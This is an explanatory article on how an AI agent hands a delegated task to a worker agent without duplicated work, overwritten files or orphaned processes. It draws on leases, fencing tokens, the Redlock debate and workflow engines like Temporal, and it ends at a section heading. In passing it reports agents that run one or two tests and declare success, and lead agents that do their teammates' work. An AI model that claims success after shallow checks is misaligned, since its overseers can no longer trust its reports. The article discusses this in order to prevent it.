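# How an AI agent should give up a task it has delegated to another agent

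## What an agent must give up when it delegates a task

When one AI agent delegates all or part of a task to another, the agent that hands it over is the delegator and the agent that receives it is the worker. The delegator must stop working on the delegated task, stop changing the files or data it covers, and end or pass on any program it started while working on the task. Otherwise, the two agents may do the same work or overwrite each other's changes, and programs may keep running with nobody in charge of them.

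### Agents, harnesses and subagents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenAI describes agents as planning and completing tasks, working with other agents and maintaining context across steps. The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the commands in it and feeds the results back. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani counts everything around the model as part of the harness, including prompts, tools, sandboxes and recovery paths.

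When an agent starts a program, the harness passes the command to the operating system, which runs it as a process. A process is a running program, and it continues until it finishes or something stops it. Dropping the task from the model's plan therefore does not stop the process.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for a particular job. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent is an isolated instance of the model with its own context window (the text the model can take into account at one time). It does its task and returns only the result, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. An ordinary subagent does not see the conversation that led to the task. It starts with the delegator's written summary of the job, some project instructions and a snapshot of the code repository, and has to find out everything else for itself.

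Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that systems of several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and that context gets lost at each handoff. It recommends multi-agent systems when irrelevant material would clutter a single agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when parts need specialised tools.

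*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition includes clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some mechanism for trust between the parties. It applies to tasks more complex than those a program would hand to a subroutine. The transfer is the important part for a handover, because if the delegator keeps using its authority over the task after the worker gains authority, the two agents only share it.

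### Three forms of delegation

In the simplest form of delegation, the delegator calls a worker and waits for the answer. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the term "agents as tools" for this pattern, in which a manager agent calls a specialist for a bounded job, such as summarising a text, and keeps ownership of the reply. The delegator cannot duplicate the work while it waits. However, waiting is no longer the rule. According to Anthropic's reference page on subagents, Claude Code now starts them in the background by default, so the delegator continues other work and receives the result later as a notification.

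A delegator can also hand over control for good. OpenAI reserves the word "handoff" for this. In its example, a triage agent passes a conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent, which is then responsible for the next response to the customer. The triage agent gets no result back unless someone builds a way to return it.

Finally, a delegator can post a task for any worker to claim. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental version in which a lead agent puts tasks on a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and a teammate that finishes one picks up the next unassigned task that is not waiting on another. Because two teammates may try to claim the same task at once, Claude Code uses a lock, a record that gives one holder exclusive use of something until the holder releases it. OpenAI's Symphony does something similar with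 an ordinary project board, where every open task gets an agent and people review the results. The idea is much older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol, which Tomašev and colleagues cite as a precedent, an agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. After a delegator posts a task, it can easily start on the work itself before any worker has claimed it.

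### A migration handed to a worker

Suppose a coding agent is adding delivery dates to an online shop. It has a test watcher running, which reruns the shop's tests whenever a file changes. The first item in its plan is a database migration, a script that adds a delivery-date column to the orders table and fills it in for old orders. The agent hands the migration to a worker, which starts in the background, and begins work on the web page where customers will see the date.

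From then on the worker owns the migration, which means only the worker may act on the task or change the files and database it covers. These are the migration script, the schema file that describes the database's tables, and the test database.

The delegator, however, has left the migration in its plan. When the web page is done, the delegator goes back to the plan, finds the migration still open, and writes its own. Two scripts now add the same column, and whichever runs second fails because the column already exists.

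Edits to the schema file can go wrong too. The delegator read the file before the handover and now saves its old copy with a small change for the web page, which erases the column the worker had just added. These are conflicting edits, and the delegator's save is also a late write, a change by a former owner after the task has passed to another agent.

The watcher is still running. Every time the worker saves a file, the watcher starts the tests, which first reset the test database where the worker is trying out its script. The worker sees its column disappear and has no good way to find out why, since it did not start the watcher and the delegator's message did not mention it. The watcher is now an orphaned process, because the agent that started it no longer has the task. If the delegator's session also ends, there may be no agent left that knows the watcher exists.

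The case is invented, but the companies that build these systems are familiar with the failures. Anthropic warns that a lead agent sometimes starts implementing tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, that teammates who edit the same file overwrite each other's changes, and that sessions of tmux, a program that keeps terminals running in the background, may persist after the Claude Code session has ended. OpenAI advises more care with parallel agents that write than with those that mostly read. In the code editor Zed, the file that starts subagents, *spawn_agent_tool.rs*, contains instructions for the delegating model not to duplicate delegated work and to give each worker a "disjoint write set", meaning files that no other worker changes. These warnings establish that the failures occur, but finding out how often requires measurement.

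The lock on claims in Anthropic's agent teams determines which teammate gets the migration, but it doesn't restrict which files the teammates can write to, so it would not have protected the schema file. This is why Anthropic separately tells users to divide the files among the teammates.

### What passes and what stays

| | At the handover | In the migration case |
|---|---|---|
| Right to write | Passes to the worker | The delegator may read the schema file but not save it |
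| Item in the delegator's plan | Ends as work to do | "Write the migration" becomes "check the migration" |
| Processes and timers | End, or pass to the worker | The delegator stops the watcher, or tells the worker about it |
| Answering for the result | Stays with the delegator | The delegator still owes the user a working feature |
| Checking the result | Stays with the delegator | The delegator runs the full tests on the finished script |
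| Power to reclaim | Stays with the delegator | The delegator can stop the worker and appoint another |

A clean handover requires suspending the delegator's own right to write for as long as the worker holds the task. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions in high-stakes domains to last only as long as the immediate task, and want the system to revoke them automatically when an agent's reputation drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. Under their rules, a worker that delegates further may pass on only the authority that the smaller task needs. These rules limit what the receiving agent gets but take nothing away from the delegator, and in the migration case the late write came from the delegator's side.

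An agent can easily forget about its timers when it delegates a task. Claude Code has tools for scheduling wake-ups and recurring jobs, and an agent that scheduled "resume the migration" before it delegated will get the reminder afterwards, when it no longer applies. A background subagent can also leave a command running after its turn ends. Anthropic has the harness notify that subagent when the command ends, which at least keeps the process linked to an agent that can deal with it.

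Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as passing accountability to the worker, but they later write about finished tasks that agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". These statements are consistent if each delegation makes the worker accountable without releasing the delegator. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a fault in C's work makes B liable to A, and B then seeks recourse from C. OpenAI follows the same principle in its multi-agent interface, where the root agent starts a tree of subagents and remains responsible for the final response.

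This principle is hard to apply to a permanent handoff, because a triage agent that has left the conversation cannot check anything. It is also hard to apply to long chains, because nobody can reasonably expect the user at the top to audit a worker several links down. Tomašev and colleagues fear an "accountability vacuum" in long chains. They propose fixed points in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human for renewed authority.

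The delegator can check the work without changing it. It can ask the worker for its status or infer progress from changes in a shared file system, database or code repository, which Tomašev and colleagues class as indirect monitoring. The greater danger is a shallow check at the end. Anthropic describes agents that run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, and recommends explicitly telling agents to run the complete suite.

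### Four conditions for a clean handover

1. There are never two effective owners. An effective owner is any agent that is acting as owner, whatever the task list records.
2. The task is never without an owner for long.
3. Once the task has passed, the former owner has no further effect on what it covers.
4. The delegator can reclaim the task, and only by an explicit step.

The first two conditions conflict in practice. A task list can change the owner's name in a single step, but agents act on what they last read, so either the delegator stops before the worker begins, which leaves a gap, or the worker begins first, which creates an overlap. A gap is usually less harmful. A ten-second gap delays a migration by ten seconds, but two agents working on it at once for that long can ruin the test database. The first condition therefore has no exceptions, while the second allows a short delay.

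The third condition concerns actions already in progress. A delegator may have accepted that the migration is no longer its responsibility and still have a write pending. For example, a code formatter it started just before the handover may rewrite the schema file half a minute later. Stopping an agent also takes time. Anthropic notes that teammates finish their current request or tool call before they shut down. Leases and fencing tokens address this problem. A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. A fencing token is a number that rises with each new owner, so that a resource can refuse an older owner's writes.

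On the fourth condition, Tomašev and colleagues say that delegators should keep the ability to switch workers in the middle of a task. Reasons to switch include a worker that stops responding, a worker that overruns its budget and an intermediate result that fails a check. The delegator's next step depends on whether the work can be undone. On a test database, it can discard the half-finished migration and appoint a new worker. If the worker had begun deleting old columns from the shop's live database, their framework would call for immediate termination or for a human to step in.

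The delegator must explicitly take the migration back, and the worker must stop, before the delegator starts writing it again. Otherwise the migration has two owners. In Claude Code, if the delegator stopped the worker, a later message from the delegator starts it again in the background. A delegator that has taken the migration back could therefore restart the worker by accident when asking it a question about the work. If the user stopped the worker, the harness rejects the message and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled.

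Reclaiming a task can also be too easy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that tasks can pass back and forth between barely qualified workers, and suggest cooldown periods and rising fees for frequent re-delegation.

### Letting go too early or too completely

A delegator might cross a migration off its plan when it sends the request, before any worker has started. But the request can be refused. By default, Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. No agent then owns the migration, and the delegator's plan has no reminder of it. It is safer for the delegator to stop writing first but keep the migration in its plan, marked as on offer, until the worker confirms that it has the task.

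Workers also drop tasks. In Anthropic's agent teams, teammates may stop after an error instead of recovering, and they sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lead may also decide that the team has finished while tasks are still open. Anthropic advises telling such a lead to keep going, and telling a lead that does its teammates' work to wait. The same lead is prone to both errors, so an instruction that addresses only one risks making the other worse. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a more mechanical safeguard that the coding agent Codex uses for batches of similar jobs. Each worker must report its result exactly once, and if one exits without reporting, the harness marks its row in the results as an error, so the delegator at least learns that the job isn't done.

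A delegator can also give up too much. It might kill a test watcher that it still needs for its own work on the web page, when it could have limited the watcher to the page's files. It might also clear what it knows about the task from its context, including the user's original request, which only it has read. If the worker then finds that some old orders were never shipped and asks what delivery date they should get, the delegator cannot answer. When the script comes back, it also cannot tell whether the worker guessed correctly.

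## The case for leases and tokens that enforce a single owner

A delegator may not know that it has lost a task. It may be waiting for a reply from the model when the harness passes the task to another agent, or a slow network may delay the message telling it to stop. It can then follow all its instructions and still overwrite the new owner's work. Supporters of leases and fencing tokens conclude that ownership should expire automatically, and that the files and databases a task covers should reject changes from a former owner, so that a handover doesn't depend on the former owner's good conduct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a worker that resumes after a pause, unaware that the scheduler has given its job to another worker. The worker has no reason to stop, so only a check at the file or database it is about to change can stop it.

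Trying to shut down the old owner before appointing a new one can fail when the network is slow. Google's *Managing Critical State* describes pairs of file servers in which each server listens for regular signals from its partner and, if they stop, sends a command to shut the partner down and takes over. On a slow network, both servers can miss the signals and send the command. They then both stay active and corrupt the data if the commands get lost, or both shut down if the commands arrive. A harness that tries to kill a stalled agent on another machine has the same problem, since it cannot tell a dead agent from one it cannot reach.

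### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the lease for workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. Before changing a file, the server needed approval from every workstation that held a copy. If one crashed, the server could wait forever. A lease limits the wait because the workstation's right to be asked expires after a set time.

Applied to a task, a lease goes through these steps:

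1. Acquire: an agent asks a lock service for the task. If no other agent holds it, the service records the agent as the holder, sets an expiry time and replies.
2. Renew: before the time runs out, the holder asks for more, and the service moves the expiry time back.
3. Release: a holder that has finished tells the service, which can give the task to another agent at once.
4. Expire: if the service receives no renewal, it waits until the expiry time and can then give the task away without contacting the old holder.

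Expiry only works if the holder stops in time, and the holder has less time than the service granted. The lease starts when the service sends its reply, but the holder can't use it until the reply arrives. The two clocks may also run at slightly different speeds. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time the holder can rely on as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the time a message spends travelling, m_proc is the time a computer needs to send or receive it (which counts twice, once at each end), and ε is an allowance for clock error. Suppose the lease is 60 seconds, a message travels for half a second, each computer needs a quarter of a second to process it, and the clock allowance is 2 seconds. The holder then has 60 − (0.5 + 0.5) − 2 = 57 seconds from the moment the reply arrives. If the delays and the allowance add up to more than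 the term, the result is zero and the lease is useless to the holder.

Gray and Cheriton's workstations mostly used their leases to read local copies, and a local read doesn't cross the network. An agent that writes to a database on another machine should stop a little earlier (another second in the example), because its last write has to reach the database before the lease ends.

Clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may reassign the task before the lease has expired by the holder's clock. The opposite errors make the holder stop too soon, which only adds some messages. The clocks do not have to show the same time of day, as long as they run at nearly the same rate and the server sends the lease's length instead of its end time.

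### Numbering the owners

In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server that granted the leases also stored the files, so every change went through the server that tracked the leases. Many later systems separate these jobs. A lock service records the owner, and the owner then writes to a file server or database that has no record of the lock.

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which usually runs on five machines. They agree on each change by majority vote, so the record of who holds a lock survives the crash of any one of them. A program that uses Chubby has a session with a 12-second lease, which is extended through a constant exchange of messages. Chubby's software on the program's side keeps a cautious estimate of when the lease ends. If that time passes without contact, the software warns the program that its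 session is in jeopardy and holds back its calls for up to 45 seconds while it tries to reach the service again. An agent's harness could similarly pause the agent's writes whenever it can't confirm that the agent still owns its task.

But pausing does not stop a write that is already on its way. Burrows describes a process that holds a lock, sends a request and then crashes. Another process then acquires the lock and changes the data before the old request arrives. The first process no longer exists, so it cannot prevent the damage.

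Chubby's remedy is the sequencer, a short string that contains the lock's name, the mode in which the process holds it, and a generation number that goes up each time the lock passes from free to held. The holder attaches the sequencer to its requests. The receiving server checks the sequencer against Chubby or the most recent one it has seen, and rejects the request if the sequencer is out of date. According to Burrows, adding this check to an existing system takes only one extra integer in the write request and one if-statement in the file server.

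Not every server at Google had that if-statement, so Chubby also has a cruder safeguard, the lock-delay. When a holder crashes or becomes unreachable, Chubby keeps its lock unavailable for up to a minute, by which time most delayed requests will have arrived. Burrows calls this imperfect. When a holder releases its lock normally, Chubby makes the lock available immediately, so the lock-delay gives no protection if a delegator releases a task properly while one of its writes is still in transit.

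Chubby's locks are advisory. They only stop other programs from taking the same lock, so a program that ignores the lock can still change the file. Burrows explains that enforcing the locks would have required Google to extensively modify other services, because the locks often protected things inside them, and that administrators needed to get at locked files for debugging.

Kleppmann (2016), a distributed systems researcher, turned the number into a general requirement and called it a fencing token. The system receiving the write has to check the token. Kleppmann points out that if the holder checks its lease just before each write, the program can still stall between the check and the write, for instance while it cleans up its memory or waits for a slow disk. The database HBase once had this bug. The network can also delay a write while the program is running normally, as in an incident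 at GitHub that held up packets for about 90 seconds. With a 60-second lease, a write delayed that long arrives at least 30 seconds after the lease ends.

etcd, a lock and configuration store, includes a small demonstration that anyone can run. One client acquires a lock and pauses, the user revokes that client's lease, and a second client acquires the lock and writes. When the first client resumes and tries to write, the storage program rejects the write because it carries the old version number.

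Jarmak applies the same rule to coding agents and calls the number an "ownership epoch". The system should check it at the head of a code branch, in the record of tasks, and in whatever software carries out effects in the outside world. Checking it when the scheduler sends out the work is too early, because the epoch guards against cases where the scheduler is wrong about which agents are alive. Jarmak does not think this requires a system as elaborate as Chubby. For a modest number of agents, one durable database can store the epochs. A change with an up-to-date epoch can still be incorrect, so it still has to pass the usual tests.

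Kleppmann recommends tokens for locks that protect correctness, but not for locks that only save effort. He distinguishes the two by asking what would happen if the lock failed. If two agents summarise the same article, the user pays a few cents more, so a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough. But data may be lost if two agents change the same database schema, so that lock needs a token.

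### A late write, second by second

Suppose the online shop's coding agent starts the database migration itself before delegating anything. It holds a 60-second lease on the migration, and the harness passes any task with an expired lease to a worker. All reads and saves of the schema file go through a small file service, which records the highest token it has received.

| Time | Event | Highest token at the file service |
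|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The delegator acquires the migration with token 33 and reads the schema file | 33 |
| 10 s | It asks the model for a new version of the file. The model provider is overloaded and the call stalls. The harness only renews leases between calls, so it sends no renewal | 33 |
| 60 s | The lease expires | 33 |
| 65 s | The lock service gives the migration to a worker with token 34 | 33 |
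| 70 s | The worker reads the schema file and presents token 34 | 34 |
| 100 s | The worker saves the file with the new delivery-date column | 34 |
| 130 s | The model's reply arrives, and the delegator saves its own version with token 33 | 34 |

If the file service records tokens but doesn't compare them, it accepts the last save. The delegator based its version on the file as it was at the start, so the worker's column disappears. This happens even though the lock service worked correctly and never recorded two owners at once. If the worker has already reported success, nobody learns of the loss until something that needs the column fails.

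If the file service compares the tokens, it rejects the save because 33 is lower than 34. The column survives, and the delegator's harness can detect from the error message that the task has moved. Only the two-minute model call is lost.

Between 65 and 70 seconds, the worker owns the task but the file service has received only token 33, so a save by the delegator at 67 seconds would still succeed. *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, the software company Hazelcast's account of building such a lock, describes this interval and requires new owners to present their token to every service before they change anything. The save at 67 seconds does little harm in this example, because the worker reads the file afterwards and sees the change. But if the worker had read the file at 70 seconds without presenting its token, the delegator could have saved at 80 seconds, and the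 worker would have unknowingly erased that change at 100 seconds. The new owner should therefore present its token before it reads anything.

### Raising the token in a voluntary handover

When the delegator hands over the migration on purpose, nobody has to wait for a lease to expire, and the harness can close this interval completely. The order of the steps matters:

1. The delegator stops sending writes for the migration and asks the lock service to transfer it.
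2. The lock service records the worker as the holder, with token 34.
3. The harness sends token 34 to the file service and to the software in front of the test database, and waits until both confirm. From then on they refuse any request with token 33.
4. The worker starts and reads the schema file.
5. The worker confirms that it has the task, and the delegator changes the item in its plan from work to do into work to check.

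No agent works on the migration between the second and fourth steps. A clean handover allows this short gap, which lasts as long as the two confirmations take. If either confirmation does not arrive, the worker does not start, and the lock service can return the task to the delegator with token 35.

This order also helps when the delegator has forgotten about a process, such as a code formatter that is still running. If the formatter's writes go through the file service, they carry token 33 and fail. The formatter still uses computing time, however, because a token can block a process's writes but can't end the process.

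The delegator reclaims the task in the same way. It asks the lock service for the migration, the service issues token 35, and the worker's remaining writes fail. This would limit the damage when a delegator in Claude Code accidentally restarts a stopped worker by sending it a message, since the restarted worker would still have token 34. An agent might also treat a rejected write as an ordinary error and try to acquire the lease again to get a newer token. The lock service refuses that request while the worker keeps renewing its lease. The delegator can get the task back only through an explicit reclaim, which should be a separate command that the harness does not issue as part of a retry.

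### Lease length when a model call takes minutes

Leases in ordinary computer systems are short. Gray and Cheriton recommended about 10 seconds. In their measurements of a file server, a 10-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what they were without leases. The total load on the server was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases could have reduced it only slightly more. Chubby's leases last 12 seconds but can lengthen to about 60 when the service is busy.

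A single call to a language model can outlast a lease. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that share documents, in which a lease on the right to write lasts 30 seconds by default. If the agent doesn't submit its new version in that time, the system treats it as crashed and goes back to the last saved version. On cloud machines where the model took more than 20 seconds to respond, Parakhin repeatedly saw the lease expire before the model had finished, and the system threw away good work. Parakhin has no formula for the right lease length, because it would depend on how model response times vary, which is not known well enough.

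A lease that is always too short can stop a task from ever finishing. If each call takes 40 seconds and the lease is 30 seconds with no renewal, every owner loses the task before it can save anything, and the task moves from agent to agent. A long lease delays recovery after a crash. If an agent with a ten-minute lease crashes after one minute, the task sits idle for the other nine.

The harness can avoid most of this by renewing the lease in the background while the model is generating. A 30-second lease is then long enough for a ten-minute call, because it only needs to expire if the harness crashes. Hazelcast's software similarly sends a regular signal for as long as the program holding the lock is running.

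Background renewal has a serious drawback for delegation. It shows that the harness is running, but not that the agent is making progress, so an agent that keeps repeating the same steps or has moved on to something else would hold its task indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton noticed a mild form of this problem in 1989. An idle workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps holding files it no longer uses, and other workstations have to wait for them. Jarmak describes a holder that renews only while it makes progress. For agents, this requires a sign of progress that the harness can observe, such as a completed tool call or a saved file. A reasonable arrangement is a short lease that the harness renews automatically, with a longer limit on how long an agent may hold a task without such a sign.

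The length of a lease matters much less when the resource checks tokens. A lease that expires too early wastes a model call, but the old owner cannot damage anything. Without the check, the lease has to be longer than the longest possible stall, and nobody knows how long that is.

### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann made his argument in a critique of Redlock, a method of locking with the data store Redis. To acquire a lock, a client sends requests to five independent Redis servers, and it holds the lock if at least three grant it. Redlock identifies each lock by a large random value. Kleppmann objected that these values have no order, so comparing two of them does not show which lock is newer. He also argued that Redlock relies on accurate clocks. For example, if client 1 holds the lock on servers A, B and C, and the clock on C jumps forward, the lock can expire early on C. Client 2 can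 then acquire it on C, D and E, so each client has acquired the lock on a majority of servers.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and designed Redlock, replied the next day on his blog under the name antirez (2016). He accepted that Redis should switch to a clock that does not jump when someone resets the time. He argued that, with that change, Redlock only needs computers that can measure a few seconds to within, say, 10%, which ordinary computers can do.

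Kleppmann had also described a client that pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and resumes after the lock has expired. To this, antirez replies convincingly that a Redlock client reads the clock before and after acquiring the lock, so when it resumes, it can tell that too much time has passed and discards the lock. However, a client that pauses just after the second reading would still carry on with an expired lock. He acknowledges this and points out that every lock that expires has the same problem.

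They disagree more deeply about tokens. Antirez questions why anyone would need a strong lock in front of a storage system that can already reject out-of-date writes. He thinks locks are most useful when the resource has no protection of its own, for example when a program moves a physical object or calls another company's service. Where the storage can check something, he thinks Redlock's random value is enough. The client marks the resource with its value, then writes only if the mark is still there.

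In the timeline above, this method would have worked, because the worker would have replaced the delegator's mark and the delegator's save at 130 seconds would have failed. But it requires as much from the file service as a fencing token does, since the service has to make a comparison before it accepts a write. It is also weaker than a fencing token if the network delays the delegator's request to set its mark until after the worker has set its own. The file service then can't determine that the delegator's mark is older, as it could with a rising number.

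A storage system that checks tokens protects the data, but without a lock two agents might each spend ten minutes on the migration before the system rejects one agent's work. The lock is there to save that effort, and both writers accept that a simple lock, rather than a strong one, is enough for this purpose.

The remaining disagreement is about resources that cannot check tokens. Kleppmann advises against using Redlock whenever correctness depends on the lock, and wants tokens enforced on every access. Sanfilippo considers Redlock safe enough for such cases if the clocks are sound. After reading his reply, Kleppmann wrote that he stood by his conclusions. Practice has since moved towards tokens, but the argument remains unsettled. *The Redlock Algorithm*, the description of the method on Sanfilippo's site, recommends fencing tokens for critical applications but still lists external resources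 without their own protection among the proper uses of Redlock. *Locks and synchronizers*, the documentation for Redisson's library of Redis locks, describes a fenced lock for protecting outside resources from a previous lock holder.

### Resources that cannot check a token

Many of the resources an agent acts on belong to this last group. A mail server sends whatever it receives from an authorised sender. A plain file system lets any program with permission save a file, without checking which lease the program holds. Some storage can test a condition before it writes. Amazon's S3 has conditional writes, for example, and Morling uses them in *Leader election with S3 conditional writes* to choose a single leader among several machines. For everything else, someone has to put a gateway in front of the resource to do the checking.

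*LeaseGuard* (2026), a design for agents with extensive permissions, puts a gateway of this kind, called a broker, between the agent and its tools. The broker first works out which file, network socket, lock or process an action would affect, so that an agent can't get around a lease by using another name for the same thing. If it can't identify the target, it refuses the action. Otherwise it looks for leases held by others. Harmless actions go ahead, but destructive ones need an explicit override if the current holder is healthy. The broker lets an action through when the action's task identifier and the identity behind it match the lease. A delegator and its worker would therefore need different identifiers, or the broker would treat them as the same owner.

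A gateway protects files only from writes that go through it. Coding agents usually have a command line, and a script that writes directly to the disk bypasses the file service. The code formatter in the migration example may well be such a script. For the token check to work, the harness would have to remove the delegator's direct write access to the covered files, for example by running its commands in a sandbox where those files are read-only. Even experienced teams find this kind of protection hard to get right. In *Leader Election*, a talk on fencing, Google engineer Medworth (2025) gives the example of a serious outage of a Google service whose operators thought they "were doing everything right".

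Some actions also cannot be undone once the gateway has let them through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. Both send their payments, but the confirmation of A's gets lost, so the system declares A dead and returns its allowance to the coordinator. B then spends that allowance as well, and A's original payment goes through. The system has now made three payments when the user authorised only two. A higher token would not have prevented this, because A was still entitled to pay when it sent its payment.

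Zhu and Wang solve this by keeping A's allowance reserved until there is reliable evidence of whether the payment happened. They use the ownership number to refuse new requests from an old owner, but never treat it as evidence that an earlier request had no effect. If the evidence never comes, the system writes off the allowance and nobody can spend it. The total therefore stays within the limit, but the system sometimes pays for less than the user authorised. For an email, the equivalent would be to let the worker send it only after checking whether the delegator's version had already gone out.

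Tokens also do little to prevent one of the original failures, duplicated work. A delegator that still has the migration in its plan can spend ten minutes writing a second script, and the file service will reject it only when the delegator tries to save it. If the delegator saves the script under a new name, the service may accept it, because a lease covers only the files that someone listed when setting it up.

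## The case for a workflow engine that owns every task

A delegator writes a second migration script because the migration is still in its plan, and a lease does not remove it from the plan. The builders of workflow engines would not let agents hold the plan at all. A workflow engine is software that durably records the state of each task and starts, retries and cancels its steps. Agents only carry out the steps it assigns. The rule in UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* is "Models solve tasks; code owns readiness, budgets, and barriers." A barrier is a point where finished work has to pass tests before later work can start.

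For the online shop, the engine would record the migration and the web page as separate steps. When an agent finishes the web page, it asks the engine for its next step, and the engine does not offer the migration because another agent has it. The delegator has no task list of its own, so it can reclaim the migration only by explicitly asking the engine to cancel or reassign the step.

### How Temporal records a task

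In Temporal, an open-source workflow engine, a workflow is a program that sets out the steps of a job. An activity is a single step that affects the outside world, such as a call to a language model or a change to a database. A harness could run a worker's whole task as one activity, or run each of the worker's actions as a separate activity.

When the workflow reaches an activity, it sends a command to the Temporal service instead of carrying out the activity itself. The service writes an event to a log and puts the activity in a queue, where a harness with free capacity picks it up. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the service only adds entries to this log and never changes old ones. If the machine running the workflow crashes, Temporal reruns the workflow's code, restores its earlier state from the log, and continues from there. The AI company Mistral offers an engine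 built on the same principle. Mistral's *Events* explains that during this replay the engine reads the results of finished activities from the log instead of repeating them.

Because the workflow engine owns every task, a delegation survives a crash of the delegator. If the delegator's context holds the only record that a worker is assigned the migration, a crash can erase that record.

The log is less useful for finding out who is working on a step right now. While an activity is running or waiting for a retry, the log contains only the event that scheduled it. Temporal writes the start event together with the event that ends the activity, so you have to query the service's live status to find out whether an agent has started on the migration. With an optional setting, the log also records which user or service requested each cancellation, in a form that the requester cannot forge.

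### Timeouts and heartbeats

A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, and Temporal does not detect one directly. The programmer instead sets limits on how long a step may take. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* describes four of them:

| Timeout | What it limits | What it would catch in the migration case |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-to-start | The wait in the queue | No agent picks up the migration |
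| Start-to-close | One attempt | An agent picks it up, then crashes or takes too long |
| Schedule-to-close | All attempts together | Agent after agent fails at it |
| Heartbeat | The time between signs of progress | The agent's machine goes silent |

The schedule-to-start limit is infinite by default, so the migration could wait in the queue forever without an owner. Temporal mostly recommends monitoring how long tasks wait instead of setting this limit.

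A heartbeat is a short message the harness sends during a step to show that the step is making progress. It can include how far the work has got. If worker A crashes after reporting that it has filled in delivery dates for the first 40,000 orders, worker B can continue from there.

The service also uses heartbeats to deliver cancellations, so a harness that sends no heartbeats cannot receive a cancellation from the service. To reduce traffic, Temporal's software holds some heartbeats back and sends one per interval of

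min(0.8 × H, 60 seconds)

where H is the heartbeat timeout. With a timeout of 60 seconds, the heartbeats are 48 seconds apart, and a cancellation can take that long to reach the agent.

### Simpler versions in Amazon SQS and Apache Airflow

Amazon SQS, a message queue, does part of this job with much less machinery. When an agent takes a task from the queue, SQS hides the task from other agents for a set time, 30 seconds by default. The agent deletes the task when it finishes. If it hasn't done so by the end of that time, the task reappears and another agent can take it. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* describes this period, which is in effect a lease on the task. The harness can keep extending the lease up to 12 hours after the agent first received the task. For a voluntary handover, the harness can set the remaining time to zero, which releases the task at once.

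SQS cannot signal the first agent to stop when its time runs out. AWS also warns that SQS may occasionally deliver a task twice even before then. For tasks that fail repeatedly, AWS recommends a separate queue where people can inspect them. This would keep a migration that no agent can complete from being retried indefinitely.

Apache Airflow, which runs data-processing jobs, records a state for each task, such as queued, running or awaiting a retry. A task can remain marked as running after its process has died, for instance if the machine runs out of memory. Airflow's developers used to call these zombie tasks. According to Apache Airflow's *Tasks*, the software periodically looks for them and either marks them as failed or retries them. But a missing heartbeat (the regular signal that a task is still running) doesn't prove that the process is dead. Kiggins (2016) reported in *how to control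 zombie killing?* that processes kept running and writing to a log after Airflow had declared their tasks zombies.

### One delegation from assignment to reassignment

Suppose Temporal assigns the migration to worker A as a single activity with a 60-second heartbeat timeout. The delegator later notices that A is calculating delivery dates from the wrong column and asks for another worker.

| Time | Event | Is A acting? |
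|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The engine records the migration as scheduled and puts it in the queue | Not yet |
| 2 s | A's harness takes the migration and sends its first heartbeat. Others follow at 50 and 98 seconds | Yes |
| 100 s | The delegator asks for another worker, and the engine records a request to cancel | Yes |
| 146 s | A's next heartbeat reaches the engine, which answers with the cancellation | Yes |
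| 160 s | A has stopped its test run and removed its half-filled column. Its harness accepts the cancellation, and the engine records that A has stopped | No |
| 161 s | The engine assigns the migration to worker B | No |

A keeps working for a minute after the request to cancel. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that a cancellation is only a request, which the activity's code can ignore. The programmer chooses whether the workflow waits for the activity to accept the cancellation. If it doesn't wait, B can start at 101 seconds and overlap with A for 59 seconds. For a migration the workflow should wait, even though a worker that never accepts will then delay the reassignment until a timeout expires.

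Waiting does not help if the engine loses contact with A. Suppose nobody asks for a cancellation, but A's machine loses its network connection at 100 seconds. The engine received the last heartbeat at 98 seconds, so the heartbeat timeout expires at 158 seconds. The engine then schedules a new attempt, and B starts at about 160 seconds. A may still be working on the migration at that point, and if it can still reach the test database, both workers can change the database.

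How long this lasts depends partly on the programming language. Some of Temporal's libraries, including those for Python and TypeScript, run their own timer on A's machine and cancel the activity about 5 seconds after the timeout, at roughly 163 seconds. In Go, a heartbeat timeout cancels the activity only after its next heartbeat, which has to wait for the network. Either way, A stops only if its code responds to the cancellation.

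If A later reports that it has finished, Temporal discards the result. This keeps the engine's record consistent, but A's changes to the test database remain. The database would still need fencing tokens to block those changes.

### Making a second run harmless

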